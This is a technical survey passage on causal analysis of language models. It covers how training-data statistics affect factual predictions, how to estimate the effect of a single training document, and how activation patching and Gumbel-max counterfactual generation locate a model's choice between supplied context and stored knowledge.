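$F$ is the fact, $P$ the phrase that expresses it, and $C$ the number of sentences in which the subject and object occur together. These three determine whether someone writes the sentence $U$. Such sentences make up the dataset $D$, which determines the model $\Theta$. The prompt $Q$ is the sentence with the object left blank, and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer.

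A path that begins with an arrow into the treatment can produce a correlation that isn't an effect. An analyst can remove such correlations by holding fixed a set of variables that meets Pearl's back-door criterion. None of the variables may be an effect of the treatment, and together they must block every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path on which it is a common cause or a link in a chain, but can open a path on which two arrows meet at that variable. In the dice game, for example, the two dice are independent, but anyone who knows their sum can work out one from the other.

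For the first feature, the treatment is $U$, and one back-door path is $U \leftarrow P \to Q \to \hat{Y}$. A natural phrase is more likely to occur in the training text and may also be easier for the model to complete. Another path runs through the fact. Holding $P$, $F$ and $C$ fixed blocks all of these paths, because they are the only direct causes of $U$. Let $\hat{O}$ be 1 if the model names the object in the sentence and 0 otherwise. The adjustment formula is then

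$$P(\hat{O} \mid do(u)) = \sum_{p,f,c} P(\hat{O} \mid u, p, f, c)\,P(p, f, c)$$

The formula adjusts only for $C$ for the link between subject and object, and only for $U$ for the link between phrase and object. Adjusting only for $U$ seems insufficient because the phrase also affects the answer through the prompt. In practice, Elazar and colleagues compare items that have the same phrase, which also blocks the path through the prompt.

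### The estimated effects

They tested 32 models that fill in a missing word: two versions of BERT, 25 copies of BERT trained with different random seeds (the MultiBERTs), four versions of ALBERT, and a RoBERTa model they trained themselves because the original's training data isn't public. They took the facts from a Wikipedia-based database and the counts from the models' training text, which was English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

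To estimate the subject–object effect, they paired each subject's most frequent object with its second most frequent. For example, the browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. They then compared how often a model named each object in response to the same prompts. Some prompts changed the meaning, such as "Safari was sold to", for which "Apple" is probably wrong. The effects are in percentage points.

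| Model | Exact sentence | Phrase and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |

In networks with random weights, the subject–object effect was within half a point of zero, but the phrase–object effect ranged from −3.5 to 3.6, so ALBERT-base's phrase–object effect of 3.1 could be noise. Effects also differed widely between kinds of fact, which the averages don't show. In the MultiBERTs, the subject–object effect was 57.7 points for manufacturers and almost zero for occupations.

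RoBERTa was trained on the same text as BERT, but its subject–object effect was less than a third as large. Elazar and colleagues suggest this is because BERT and ALBERT also learned to judge whether sentences belong together. Whatever the reason, the effect of a data statistic depends on how the model learns from the data.

Elazar and colleagues write that 18.54 percent of BERT-base's predictions will be based on the most frequent object. This claim is stronger than their comparison supports, because they used one trained model and one training text throughout. The figure is the difference between how often the model predicts the most frequent object and how often it predicts the second most frequent. It equals the effect of changing the training text only if the two objects differ in nothing but frequency.

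They acknowledge that an unmeasured common cause would bias the estimates and that nobody can test for its absence. One likely candidate is an object's overall frequency. "France" occurs with many subjects, and a model may favor it whatever the prompt. Another is how well known a fact is, since people state famous facts in many wordings and a model can learn from any of them.

Some measured confounders are a problem too. Elazar and colleagues sort the co-occurrence counts into five ranges, the highest being everything above 1,000. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany. Both counts fall in the top range, so the adjustment treats them as equal. For the exact-sentence effect, they compare the same fact in different phrases, because a given fact in a given phrase either occurs in the text or doesn't. The phrase is a confounder, so this effect may partly reflect easier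 wording.

### Selecting a corpus and imposing one

Researchers can more easily study how much such confounding matters when they generate the training text themselves. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) do this with probabilistic finite automata in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. Such an automaton produces a string by moving at random between a fixed set of states and writing a symbol at each move. The researchers therefore know the correct probability of every symbol.

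Their graph has four variables: the automaton $A$, the dataset $D$, the learned model $L$ and its performance $M$. The arrows are

$$A \to D, \qquad D \to L, \qquad L \to M, \qquad A \to M$$

$M$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the automaton's probabilities and the model's, restricted to the symbol or state under study, so a lower $M$ is better. The back-door path is $D \leftarrow A \to M$, because the automaton $A$ affects both which strings occur and how hard they are to learn.

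Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a property of the dataset, such as containing a certain symbol exactly 100 times. A researcher can select the datasets that happen to have the property, or impose it on datasets from every automaton:

$$E[M \mid D \in \mathcal{P}] = \sum_a E[M \mid a, D \in \mathcal{P}]\,P(a \mid D \in \mathcal{P})$$

$$E[M \mid do(D \in \mathcal{P})] = \sum_a E[M \mid a, D \in \mathcal{P}]\,P(a)$$

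Only the weights differ. Selection gives more weight to automata that often produce the property. Suppose easy and hard automata are equally common, and that 90 percent of datasets from easy ones contain few examples of the symbol, while 90 percent of those from hard ones contain many. With some invented divergences, the two averages are:

| Examples in the dataset | Easy automaton | Hard automaton | Average when selecting | Average when imposing |
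|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Many | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

More examples help with both kinds of automaton, but selection makes them look harmful.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found a reversal like this in 50-state automata. When they set how many times a symbol occurred, the divergence fell as the number grew. When they left the number to chance, the divergence rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell, because the automata that rarely produced the symbol were easier to learn. In another experiment, they varied only the probabilities of a 40-state automaton, not its structure. At three of the eight states shown, the two estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten or more when there were few examples. At another state, the two curves were almost parallel.

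A random corpus almost never has a count far from its usual value, so the program has to build the required count into the strings. For every state, it calculates the probability that the rest of a string will contain the target a given number of times. It divides the required total among the strings, then builds each string step by step, choosing only moves that still allow the string to reach its share.

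The resulting corpora are the ones the automaton would have produced with that count, so other features of the corpus can change with the count. For example, if the number of strings is fixed, more uses of one transition may mean longer strings and therefore more training text. The intervention removes confounding by the automaton but doesn't isolate the count from these other features.

### The effect of having seen a text

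In natural language, it's easier to define the presence of a particular document than the frequency of a task. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure the effect of including one document $x$ in the training set $S$:

$$\text{mem}(x) = E_{S \ni x}[M(S, x)] - E_{S \not\ni x}[M(S, x)]$$

Here $M(S,x)$ is the share of tokens in document $x$ that a model trained on $S$ predicts correctly, given the preceding tokens. They trained 400 models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. Because documents were assigned to models at random, no back-door adjustment is necessary.

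For a news story about a suspended student in Texas, the effect was 0.28, meaning that models trained on the story predicted its tokens with accuracy 28 percentage points higher than models that weren't. For an automatically generated notice about stock options, the effect was only 0.04, because many similar notices remained when that one was absent. Among documents with near-duplicates, the effect tended to be smaller when there were more copies (correlation −0.39). Similarly, removing one article about Jean-Claude Juncker would probably not remove his first name from a model's prior knowledge. To measure the effect of knowing the name, a researcher would have to remove every text that contains it.

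The same models also show how training on one document affects predictions about another. Training on one news report about a book by the former Pope Benedict raised accuracy by 12 points on a nearly identical report from another website. For most pairs of documents, the effect was close to zero.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and inserted invented biographies and other texts into a single training run, each a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256. With 16 copies of a biography and 100 billion training tokens, the largest model could identify a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt included the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate if the prompt included only the name. The effect of the training text therefore depends on the input, an interaction like the one in the "Jean-Claude"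 example. The same number of copies had less effect in a model trained on 500 billion tokens.

### Training data also affects how a model uses its input

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small transformers on biographies of 50,000 invented people and kept another 50,000 people out of the training data. They asked the models about the first group both without a passage and with one that contradicted the training data, and about the second group with a passage. Like MemoReason's fictitious articles, the passages about the second group test how a model uses a document when it has no prior knowledge of the subject. Adding a test of the first group with passages that agree with the training data would complete the comparison and make it possible to estimate the interaction between prior knowledge and the passage.

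When each training document described a person only once, the model learned the facts but couldn't use a passage about someone new. When documents repeated the facts in different words, it learned to do both, but when a passage contradicted what it had learned, it followed the passage even if it knew the facts well. Kim and colleagues then changed 1 percent of the facts in the first paragraph about a person, so that it sometimes contradicted the second. This was enough to make the model come to prefer its prior knowledge as training went on.

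It also made the model worse at using passages about new people, with an accuracy of 31.5 percent at the end of training. When some people occurred much more often than others in the training data, accuracy was 84.0 percent. The model then tended to rely on its prior knowledge for the most frequent people and on the passage for the rarest. Fouilhé and colleagues found a correlation between a name's frequency and reliance on memory in many finished models, and this result supports a causal interpretation of it.

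These results complicate the idea of removing prior knowledge by changing the training text, because a change that removes facts may also alter how the model uses a document. Later training can also shift the balance between prior knowledge and the document. Pythia-6.9B gave the answer from its training data in 87 percent of conflicts before instruction tuning and 18 percent after. But the direction of the shift varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training lowered the share of memorized answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3.

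### What retraining buys and costs

Retraining lets researchers define "without prior knowledge" precisely, as never having trained on a specified set of texts. A network with random weights lacks that knowledge too, but it also lacks grammar and the ability to use a document. Because retraining takes so much computation, such experiments have mostly used small models or artificial text. Zhang and colleagues used models with about 112 million parameters, and Kim and colleagues used models with eight layers.

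Running several experiments at once can save money. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) made ten separate changes to the training of models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, affecting 1.8 percent of the training tokens. They replicated five earlier studies this way. The changes could have influenced one another and confounded the results, so they tested for interactions by briefly continuing to train existing models, and found that the interactions were negligible.

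Even if cost is no obstacle, a retrained model differs from the original in more than the chosen texts. Zhang and colleagues averaged over hundreds of models because randomness in training would hide the effect of one document in a comparison of just two. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that such an average describes a model architecture under a training procedure, not any particular model.

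Their alternative uses saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. Let $\overline{Y}_c(g)$ be the average log probability, at step $c$, of texts that the model trained on at step $g$, and let $\infty$ stand for texts it never trained on. The estimate is

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\overline{Y}_c(g) - \overline{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\overline{Y}_c(\infty) - \overline{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

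If the log probability of the training texts rises by 10 and that of the other texts by 7, the estimated effect of training on the first group is 3. This assumes that both would have risen by the same amount if the model had not trained on the first group, which is plausible when the training texts and their timing are chosen at random.

Among the Pythia models, the effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger ones, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting effect. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many earlier batches was no longer statistically significant, and the most recent batches had the largest effects. The method describes a specific model without retraining it, but it only gives averages over groups of texts, so it can't show what that model would have predicted if one article had been missing from its training data.

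## Locating the choice between context and memory inside the model

Most of the measurements so far compare a model's answers under different inputs or different training. A persuasion score measures how far a passage moves an answer, but not which part of the network is responsible for the change. To find that part, researchers edit the numbers the network computes between input and output.

A language model consists of a stack of layers. For every token, the network keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, and each layer adds to these numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, the total at the last token determines the logits for the next token.

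### Copying an activation from one run into another

The standard method is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves the activation at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replaces the activation at the same layer and token with the saved one, and lets the later layers recompute. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

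Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models, treating a neuron or an attention head as the mediator. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They define the total effect as the relative change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 = 92.6$. For the indirect effect, the sentence stays the same and only the mediator takes its value from the run with "man":

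$$NIE = E\left[\frac{Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}}{Y_{x^*}} - 1\right]$$

Here $x^*$ is the original sentence, $x$ the sentence with "man", $Z$ the mediator and $Y$ the ratio. This is Pearl's natural indirect effect on a relative scale.

Researchers can run the same case under both conditions, which they can't do in a drug trial. They can therefore compute the effect for each sentence and don't need Pearl's independence condition.

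In a small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, so they interacted little. This surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is nonlinear.

Patching leaves the weights unchanged, so researchers who want to study prior knowledge this way again use contexts that contradict it.

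### Two early studies: Fakepedia and Atlas

In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) built Fakepedia, a dataset of paragraphs that support false statements. They started with facts that GPT2-XL could recall, replaced the answers to get 21,308 false statements, and had a language model write a paragraph supporting each one, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. An answer is "grounded" if it follows the paragraph. On multiple-choice questions without an instruction to rely on the text, Mistral-7B gave the grounded answer 90 percent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 1 percent.

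To see what happens inside the network, they adapted a method called causal tracing, which uses three runs. The clean run gives an answer $o$, and the researcher saves all the activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher disturbs part of the prompt, and the answer's probability changes to $P_*(o)$. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, but with one activation $h$ set back to its clean value. The indirect effect of $h$ is

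$$IE = P_*^{\text{clean}(h)}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Earlier researchers had corrupted the prompt with random noise, and the results depended heavily on how much noise they added. Monea and colleagues instead replaced the tokens of the subject's name with special non-text tokens. They also restored activations in groups, because the effects of single activations don't simply add up. In the main experiments, each group covered all layers at one token, which made the computation 48 times faster for GPT2-XL.

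In both GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect on ungrounded answers. Other researchers had already linked MLPs at this position to the recall of stored facts. No component stood out for grounded answers, which led Monea and colleagues to conclude that grounding is spread across the network. A classifier that used only the measured effects could tell grounded from ungrounded answers with 92.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

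The conclusion about grounding may partly reflect which words the researchers masked. Hiding "Eiffel Tower" tests how the name contributes to the answer, and an answer copied from a paragraph may depend less on the name than a recalled one. The comparison between the two kinds of answer is also observational, because they sorted the answers after the model gave them.

Later studies also connect MLPs with reliance on memory. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReDeEP* that the MLPs in the later layers of Llama-2-7B changed the predicted words more when the model contradicted or went beyond a correct passage. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* that errors about tables and graphs consistently coincide with the MLPs failing to represent the supplied facts, while the role of attention varies more between tasks.

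Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied Atlas, a model trained together with a system that retrieves passages for it. They kept only questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage, so that both sources were available. Then they replaced the answer in the passage with another name and measured

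$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{substitute} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{context})}$$

The total effect is the change in $Y$ caused by the replacement. It was usually large, so Atlas relied more on the context than on its memory. The effect passed almost entirely through the activations at the replaced name.

Whether Atlas copied a name depended on the rest of the passage, as these answers to "What is the capital of Sweden?" show:

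| Passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 0.64 |

In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson added noise to the activations of either the subject ("Sweden") or the words that express the relation ("capital of"), then restored them piece by piece. The subject and relation mattered about equally on average, mainly in the early layers, while the name to copy mattered more in the later layers. They interpret this as a check of whether the passage is relevant, followed by copying. The check is evidently crude, because the second passage in the table doesn't mention a capital.

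They also report that the total effect was larger when Atlas copied the substitute than when it kept the true answer. This was almost guaranteed, because they sorted the questions by the same change that the total effect measures. They acknowledge that a general language model given a passage in its prompt may behave differently from Atlas, whose training included retrieved passages of varying quality.

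### A single direction that switches between sources

Both of those studies restored whole activations. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. Their prompts combine a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", with a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B until it usually followed the instruction, answering "Paris" from memory or "London" from the context.

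Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from one run to the other was enough to switch the answer. They then trained a vector $u$ of length 1 at layer 16 so that copying only the component along $u$ would have the same result:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + (u^\top h_s - u^\top h_t)\,u$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation in the run they edit and $h_s$ is the activation in the run they copy from. Next they removed the instruction and set the component by hand, to 6 for an answer from the context and −6 for an answer from memory. The model gave both correct answers for 83 percent of the questions, compared with 95 percent when it had the instructions. The same direction worked for 73 percent in the model they had not fine-tuned.

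The direction therefore controls the choice. But Minder and colleagues found it by searching for a vector that changes the answer, so its ability to do so doesn't show that the model relies on it when unedited. They do have some evidence that it does, since the better a model was at the task, the more its component along $u$ differed between the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908.

### Fixing the claim and varying its authority

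In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) test whether unedited models use such a direction. The two prompts in a pair contain the same false claim and differ only in how much authority they give it. For example, one prompt is "The grass is definitely purple" and the other is "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The model then completes "The grass is", and the researchers compare the logits of 12 colors. Qwen2.5-7B chose the false color for about 90 percent of the high-authority prompts and 14 percent of the low-authority ones.

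They calculated the direction from other prompts, in which the claim is true. There the context and memory support the same color, so the direction can't simply represent which of the two answers the model is about to give. At layer $\ell$, let $\mu_{H,\ell}$ and $\mu_{L,\ell}$ be the average activations at the last token under high and low authority. Then

$$d_\ell = \mu_{H,\ell} - \mu_{L,\ell}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{d_\ell}{\lVert d_\ell \rVert}$$

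Adding $4d_\ell$ at one layer raised the share of low-authority prompts on which Qwen followed the context from 14 to 76 percent. Subtracting $3d_\ell$ lowered the share for high-authority prompts from 90 to 6 percent. A random vector of the same length had much less effect. But these edits are three or four times as large as the average natural difference, so ordinary prompts might never produce such activations.

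The main experiment exchanges only values that occur naturally. Let $z_\ell = s_\ell^\top h_\ell$ be the component of an activation along the authority direction. To give a low-authority prompt the component from its high-authority partner, the researchers compute

$$h'_{L,\ell} = h_{L,\ell} + (z_{H,\ell} - z_{L,\ell})\,s_\ell$$

They also make the reverse swap. Each swap takes place at eight layers, and the rest of the network recomputes after every edit. With $p$ for the share of prompts on which the model follows the context, and the arrow pointing from the source of the value to the prompt that receives it, the score is

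$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

The formula adds the effects of both swaps but divides by the gap only once, so the score would be 200 percent if each swap completely reversed the model's behavior. Half the score is the average share of the gap that one swap closes.

| Model | Gap closure | Average for one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 34% |
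| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 15% |

So even in Qwen, a swap along the authority directions reproduces about a third of the difference that authority makes.

In Pearl's terms, if low authority is the reference, the score's first bracket is the natural indirect effect through the authority directions, and the second is the total indirect effect. The two differ by the interaction, so averaging them assigns half of the interaction to the directions. For the aspirin patient, the natural indirect effect is 0 and the total indirect effect is 1, which gives a gap closure of 100 percent. A treatment that works half directly and half through aspirin, without any interaction, would also score 100 percent. Reporting the two swap effects separately would distinguish these cases, which the score alone can't do.

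The result is more specific to authority in some models than in others. One kind of control direction was built from differences between pairs of real activations. In Qwen, swaps along these directions closed less than 2 percent of the gap on average and always less than 5 percent. Llama's score was 2.9 times that of its strongest control of this kind, and OLMo's was 2.2 times. A second kind of control approximates the overall variation of the activations. Llama's score was only 1.2 times that of this control, and OLMo's was only marginally higher than its own.

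A direction based on source credibility, cited evidence or consensus also worked on prompts that used the other two, but changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted Qwen's behavior by only about one percentage point.

### Moving the direction or the value to another task

Shih and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen with questions about what objects are made of. Directions calculated from the material prompts closed 57 percent of the authority gap on these questions, compared with 9 percent for directions from the color task and 4 percent for the strongest control. On color questions, the material directions closed 21 percent of the gap, compared with 74 percent for the color directions.

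All of these swaps used values from the task under test and took only the direction from elsewhere. When the researchers instead inserted values from color prompts along the material directions, they closed 68 percent of the gap. When they mixed up which values came from high-authority prompts, they closed 8 percent.

The 68 percent may be weak evidence for a shared representation of authority. Replacing the individual values with one average for high authority and one for low worked about equally well. The color prompt may therefore supply little more than a binary signal, while the material direction determines where in the activation that signal has an effect.

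The researchers also tried swapping more than one direction per layer. They calculated the extra directions from prompts where context and memory disagree, and tested them on 24 new subjects. The average share of the gap that a swap closed rose from 33 percent with one direction to 69 percent with two and 84 percent with four.

These additional directions failed the controls. When the researchers shuffled the authority labels and recalculated the directions, all 99 shuffled versions with two directions did at least as well as the real ones, as did 66 of 99 with four directions. One likely reason is that activations in late layers already reflect the coming answer, so copying more of an activation copies more of the answer, whatever the labels were. In the extreme case, copying the entire activation at the last token after the last layer always reproduces the other run's answer, but doesn't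 show how the model reached it.

In a further experiment with facts about states and countries, the direction from one set of facts separated high from low authority in the other with an AUC of at least 0.995. But swapping along that direction at any one of Qwen's 28 layers changed the share of context-following answers by at most 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states, while the gaps between high and low authority were 0.454 and 0.492.

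That contrast is weaker than it looks, because these swaps changed one layer at a time, while the color experiment changed eight. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that repeated swaps might have had more effect. Another result from the same experiment is more convincing. When they added redundant sentences to the prompts, such as statements that each entity is itself, the authority gaps shrank to 0.120 and 0.065. Authority then made little difference to the answers but was still almost perfectly decodable.

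### Information, control and use

These experiments support three different claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The activation carries information about authority | Predict authority from the activation | AUC of at least 0.995 for states and countries |
| Editing the activation changes the answer | Add a multiple of the direction | Context-following rises from 14 to 76 percent |
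| The unedited model uses the activation to choose | Swap natural values and compare with controls | One swap closes about a third of the gap |

A probe that predicts whether an answer came from a passage or from memory, like the one Brink and colleagues trained, is evidence only that the model's activations contain this information. As Vig and colleagues noted in 2020, an activation may contain information by coincidence, without affecting the output.

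It's less obvious why an edit can change the answer without revealing how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens with the same swap formula. Consider an activation with just two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but it is the same for both prompts. Suppose we now swap the component along the diagonal, $s = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with some invented values:

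| Activation | First number (ignored) | Second number (affects the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B after the swap | 1 | 1 |

The swap changes the second number to 1, a value it has in neither run, and this may change the answer. The unedited model uses neither number to distinguish the prompts, but if the answer changes, a researcher could easily conclude that the diagonal direction carries the difference between the prompts to the output.

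Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in real models, mostly inside MLPs, and argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The authority experiments avoid some of the risk, because they make swaps in the residual stream and use an average difference as the direction instead of searching for one that changes the answer.

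An intervention that uses only natural values can still produce an unnatural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof in which the natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center. This departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers a computation that never happens in ordinary use.

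Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect edits that change a model's answer through a pathway it doesn't normally use. In four language models, they planted extra pathways that were inactive on every test prompt and that only an edit could activate. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of how far an edit moves an activation from its natural values were worse than chance at identifying edits that had worked through a planted pathway. When Liu and Chen searched for a direction that changes the answer, 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits on this task depended mainly on planted pathways, provided that those pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons.

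In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on such unusual activity in later layers. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on a task about singular and plural verbs, for a search method that excluded the directions most likely to be the real ones. Because of that exclusion, the figure doesn't carry over to the authority swaps, even though they use the same model. But it shows that comparing one direction with another, as Shih and colleagues do, isn't a complete check. They also measure only the next word, so their experiment can't show what else an edit would change in a longer text.

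### Written steps as mediators

The text that a model writes before its answer is also a mediator, and anyone can edit it without searching for a direction. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which the answer follows mechanically from a written structure. In one, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted statements as true or false and adding up the score. The researchers change some of the marks, leave the student's answer unchanged, and ask for the score again. The other tasks are checking claims with a list of yes-or-no questions, checking statements about tables with a query, and predicting a program's output from a written trace of its steps.

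They tested 12 models and turned off built-in reasoning in those that had it. On three of the four tasks, the answer matched the structure both before and after an edit in roughly 20 percentage points fewer cases than it matched before the edit. They conclude that such structures act as influential context rather than stable mediators.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model has to succeed twice for one share and only once for the other. If a model always uses the rubric but makes independent arithmetic errors in 20 percent of cases, the shares are 0.80 and 0.64. It's more informative to compare the matches before and after the edit, as here for the largest model, Qwen3-235B:

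| Task | Match before the edit | Match after the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Checking claims | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Checking statements about tables | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In grading, the edit did not change the share of matches, and 0.70 is about what independent errors would produce ($0.83^2 = 0.69$). For programs, the drop is real, probably because a capable model can work out the output from the code and ignore the edited trace. In claim checking, the models averaged 82 percent accuracy without any list of questions, so they didn't need the list to reach a verdict.

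When the models instead passed the structure to a tool that computed the answer, the difference between the two shares mostly fell below 0.03. Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the original difference came from trouble with the calculation. But the tool also prevents a model from answering directly from the original input, so the improvement doesn't show whether the original difference came from the calculation or from answering directly.

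Telling the models to trust the edited structure had inconsistent results. In grading, training Qwen3-8B on example answers that follow the edits raised the share of cases where its answer matched the structure both before and after the edit, from 0.52 to 0.73. In claim checking, the same training raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92, but that share stayed at about 0.30.

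## What one particular output would have been without the document

Suppose a model has written a summary that contains "Jean-Claude", and someone wants to know what that summary would have been without the article. This is a counterfactual question, on the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, and answering it means removing the article while keeping the random draws that produced the summary. The software usually draws each token at random, so if the model is rerun with new draws, they can change the summary too. If the software always picks the most likely token, there are no draws to keep, and rerunning the model without the article is enough.

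*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that writes that its favorite color is blue, "the color of the sea". If the model generates the text after "blue" again, it may write "Thanks for asking" instead, even though the input is the same. An ordinary rerun with "purple" in place of "blue" may change the subject in the same way. When the rerun reuses the original random draws, the model writes that purple is the color of lavender.

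### Separating the draw from the probabilities

A method called the Gumbel-max trick separates a model's random draws from its logits. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the software draws a number $u_v$ between 0 and 1, converts it to a noise value $g_v$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$y_t = \arg\max_v \left(\ell_v + g_v\right), \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$$

Noise of this form has a standard Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly its ordinary probability. With two tokens, for example, the difference between two independent Gumbel values is below $z$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the first token wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\ell_1-\ell_2)})$, which is the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities.

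The equation makes the language model a structural causal model. The logits depend on the weights, the input and the earlier tokens, and $g$ is the noise term. Once the noise is fixed, the whole text follows from the input. A counterfactual text then takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise. The model processes the original input and the observed text, and at each token the software draws noise values under which the observed token has the highest total.
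2. Change the input or the model, and leave the noise alone.
3. Generate the text again from the first token, adding the same noise to the new logits.

Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the first step gives a range of counterfactual texts. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, draw the winning total first and then draw noise for the other options that keeps their totals below it. Chatzi and colleagues don't need to infer the noise, because their software saves the state of the random number generator at every token. Each change to the input then gives a single counterfactual text.

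In concurrent work that Chatzi and colleagues discuss, Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from finished text and change the model instead of the input. Comparing the original text with the regenerated one shows how an edit to the network changed that particular output. They found that common editing techniques have considerable unwanted side effects. Removing a document uses the same construction, except that the second step replaces the article with a reference input. The third step regenerates every word, so the result includes the article's influence through earlier words, which CoCo and context-aware decoding leave out.

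### The London example

Suppose a model must answer with one of two cities, and "London" has a probability of 0.8 with the document and 0.3 without it. Let $D$ be the other city's noise minus London's. The model answers "London" if $D$ is below London's logit minus the other city's, which is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ with the document and $\log(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$ without it.

If the model answered "London" with the document, $D$ must have been below 1.39. If $D$ was also below −0.85, the model would have answered "London" without the document too. If $D$ was between the two values, the answer would have changed. The chance of $D$ falling between them is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, so $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5 percent, of the observed "London" answers would have changed. All the outputs that named the other city despite the document would still have named it without the document.

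A different noise model can give a different share. Let $a$ be the probability that the answer is "London" both with and without the document. The two known probabilities then determine the rest:

| | "London" without the document | Other city without the document |
|---|---|---|
| "London" with the document | $a$ | $0.8 - a$ |
| Other city with the document | $0.3 - a$ | $a - 0.1$ |

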